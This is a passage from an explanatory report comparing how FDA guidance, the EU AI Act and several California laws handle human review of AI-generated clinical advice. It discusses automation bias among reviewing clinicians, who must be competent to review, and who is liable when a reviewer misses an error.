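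The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026 without first seeking public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the new guidance with the 2022 version. In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options. Such software still fails the third condition, but the agency now does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It can withdraw this leniency later. The new guidance also allows more general explanations of how software works and advises developers to avoid overloading users with information.

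One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Such software could recommend nitrofurantoin to a doctor without FDA review, but only if no other drug is appropriate, and NICE lists two first-choice drugs for an ordinary bladder infection. Someone has to decide what accepted practice allows before anyone can tell whether this condition is met.

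Advice to patients falls outside the exemption because the third condition mentions only professionals. The FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The same sentence about nitrofurantoin could therefore be exempt when shown to a doctor but regulated when shown to a patient. This distinction makes sense if the exemption relies on a competent reader, because laypeople in the experiments rarely caught plausible errors.

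In practice, patients may get less protection than this suggests. Under other policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software, including products for patients. Whether software is a device also depends on its intended use, so the developer of a general chatbot can argue that it did not build the product to give medical advice. The woman with the bladder infection may therefore get an answer that neither a regulator nor a professional has checked.

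### Seeing the basis for advice and being able to judge it

The fourth condition concerns what developers intend the software to enable. Developers can meet it by giving professionals suitable information, and need not show that professionals use that information to catch mistakes. In one example of acceptable software, which suggests treatments for kidney failure, the FDA simply expects the professional to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind it.

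The evidence on clinicians gives reason to doubt this assumption. The dermatology physicians who used CORA were most likely to give up a correct answer when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. Showing the basis for the advice may therefore reassure a reader when it should not.

A professional may also lack the knowledge to assess the basis for a recommendation. A family doctor can read a study on restarting nivolumab after a severe reaction, but may not know whether the patients in the study resemble their own. A language model's explanation can also be convincing without describing how the model arrived at the recommendation.

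Omissions are a problem for this rule too. The FDA recognises that automation bias can make a professional fail to act because the software gave no prompt. It recommends that software list missing information. This would help with facts the developer knew to ask for, such as whether the patient is pregnant, but not with a diagnosis the software never considered.

Excluding urgent decisions is sensible, but urgency is only one cause of hurried review. A doctor with 80 routine AI-written messages to approve before the end of the day has little time for each, even if none is urgent. Whether a professional can properly review advice therefore depends on their workload, which the developer doesn't control, as well as on the software.

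The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the condition. Those tests would be more useful if they included planted errors. A developer could give the intended users a normal workload, insert a known number of wrong and incomplete recommendations, and report the share that the users caught. The trials with planted errors show that such tests are feasible, at least with written cases.

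### Europe's requirement of competence

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

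A reviewer who spots an error but lacks the authority to stop the advice doesn't protect the patient. A junior doctor might know enough to question an AI's plan but work in a hospital where only a consultant may change it. Unlike the American exemption, Article 26 also makes the hospital responsible for choosing a suitable overseer.

The Act doesn't define how much competence a reviewer needs. A hospital could cite a licence, a training course or test results. A course certificate alone is weak evidence of competence, since training did not prevent automation bias in the Pakistani trial. The requirement doesn't cover patients who use a chatbot at home, because the Act's duties for users exclude personal, non-professional use.

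None of these duties apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU postponed them with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those for emergency triage of patients. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, they will apply from August 2, 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Those products include medical devices.

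### California's named reviewers

California has gone further than most states in writing down who must review what. Three of its laws cover different uses of AI:

| Law | What it covers | Who reviews or decides |
|---|---|---|
| AB 3030 | AI-written messages to patients about their clinical information | Any licensed or certified health care provider, if the clinic wants to leave out a disclaimer |
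| SB 1120 | Insurers' decisions to deny, delay or change care as not medically necessary | A licensed physician or other provider competent in the specific clinical issues |
| AB 1979 | AI advice that informs care in hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | A licensed provider acting within the limits of the licence |

The California Legislature's *California AB 3030 Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services* (2024), which took effect on January 1, 2025, requires clinics that send patients AI-written messages about their clinical information to state that AI wrote them and explain how to reach a human. It exempts any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

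The exemption treats human review as a substitute for warning the patient. That is reasonable if the reviewer would catch a serious error. If the reviewer only skims the message, the patient gets little protection in place of the warning. She would also have less reason to question the message, even though she may be the only person who knows that it assumes something false about her.

SB 1120, which took effect on the same day, is stricter because it requires the reviewer to be competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues in the case, according to the California State Senate. A licence alone would not necessarily qualify a dermatologist to refuse someone's cancer treatment. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) explains that the rule also covers companies that review claims for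 an insurer, so an insurer can't avoid it by outsourcing. Washington and Utah have similar rules on insurers' decisions, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*.

The NOHARM cases suggest that difficult treatment decisions need a reviewer matched to the case. California requires this when an insurer refuses care, but not when a clinic sends a patient advice. This may be because insurers save money by refusing care, which gave legislators more reason to distrust their software.

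The governor signed AB 1979 on September 30, 2026. It requires health facilities and medical offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs care. It also forbids them to let AI independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or to let it direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

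The bill's wording changed a good deal, and CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the successive versions. An earlier one required facilities to ensure that a professional actually exercised independent judgement when approving a decision based on AI, and that no clinical decision rested solely on the AI's output. The California Hospital Association objected in its *AB 1979 Oppose Unless Amended Assembly Floor Alert* that hospitals would be legally responsible for something only the individual clinician can do. The association dropped its opposition after the amendments.

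The hospitals' objection was reasonable, because an outsider can't tell whether a doctor has thought about a recommendation or just clicked to approve it. But the final version protects only the opportunity to check, so a clinic could comply even if its doctors approved every recommendation unread, as long as they were free to do otherwise. A requirement to measure how often doctors catch planted errors would have avoided the objection, because a hospital can run that test itself.

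### Who is responsible for an error that the reviewer missed

When a clinician is named as the reviewer, an injured patient knows whom to complain about, and the clinician usually has insurance that can pay compensation. The clinician also has a reason to read the advice carefully, because they could be held liable or lose their licence. If responsibility were spread across a developer, a hospital and a doctor, each could blame the others, and the patient might have to sue all three to find out what went wrong.

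The objection is that the clinician may be blamed for errors nobody could reasonably have caught. Suppose a physician reviews 10,000 AI recommendations over a few years and 20 of them contain severe errors. If she catches three-quarters of those, which is probably better than most reviewers, five will still reach patients with her approval. Each patient's lawyer will show the jury one recommendation, with the error pointed out, and not the 15 she caught.

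In principle, malpractice law already deals with this, because missing an error is negligent only if a competent doctor would have caught it. The radiology experiments give some reason to doubt that this works in practice. Even when the radiologist had reviewed the scan twice, 53% of the mock jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The jurors knew that the bleed was there and the patient had suffered as a result, which can make an error look easier to spot than it was.

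A second Californian bill, AB 2575, addresses the risk that developers and hospitals might avoid liability by blaming the clinician. According to CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026), the bill would stop anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software from arguing that the clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause, which is an event that breaks the legal link between an earlier wrong and the harm. A patient could then hold the developer or hospital liable even though a doctor had approved the advice.

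According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), the version of the bill it reviewed in May would also bar employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding the software or for relying on it. The worker would still have to meet the standard of care, so the clinician's own liability would not change. The developer and hospital, however, could no longer escape liability by pointing to the clinician.

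On August 28, 2026, the Senate refused to pass the bill, with 18 votes in favour and 10 against, then agreed to reconsider it (LegiScan, *CA AB2575*, 2026). National Nurses United, a nurses' union, later reported that the bill had passed the legislature.

Shared liability has drawbacks too. Developers might charge more or stop selling useful tools, and a clinician who expects others to pay may read less carefully. Still, sharing liability fits the evidence on reviewers better than holding one person liable for everything. A doctor can fairly be held liable for approving a drug that the patient's record lists as an allergy, but the hospital decides how many messages she must review in an hour and whether she can open the record. If the software cites a study that doesn't exist or omits a question about fever, the developer is best placed to find and fix the fault.
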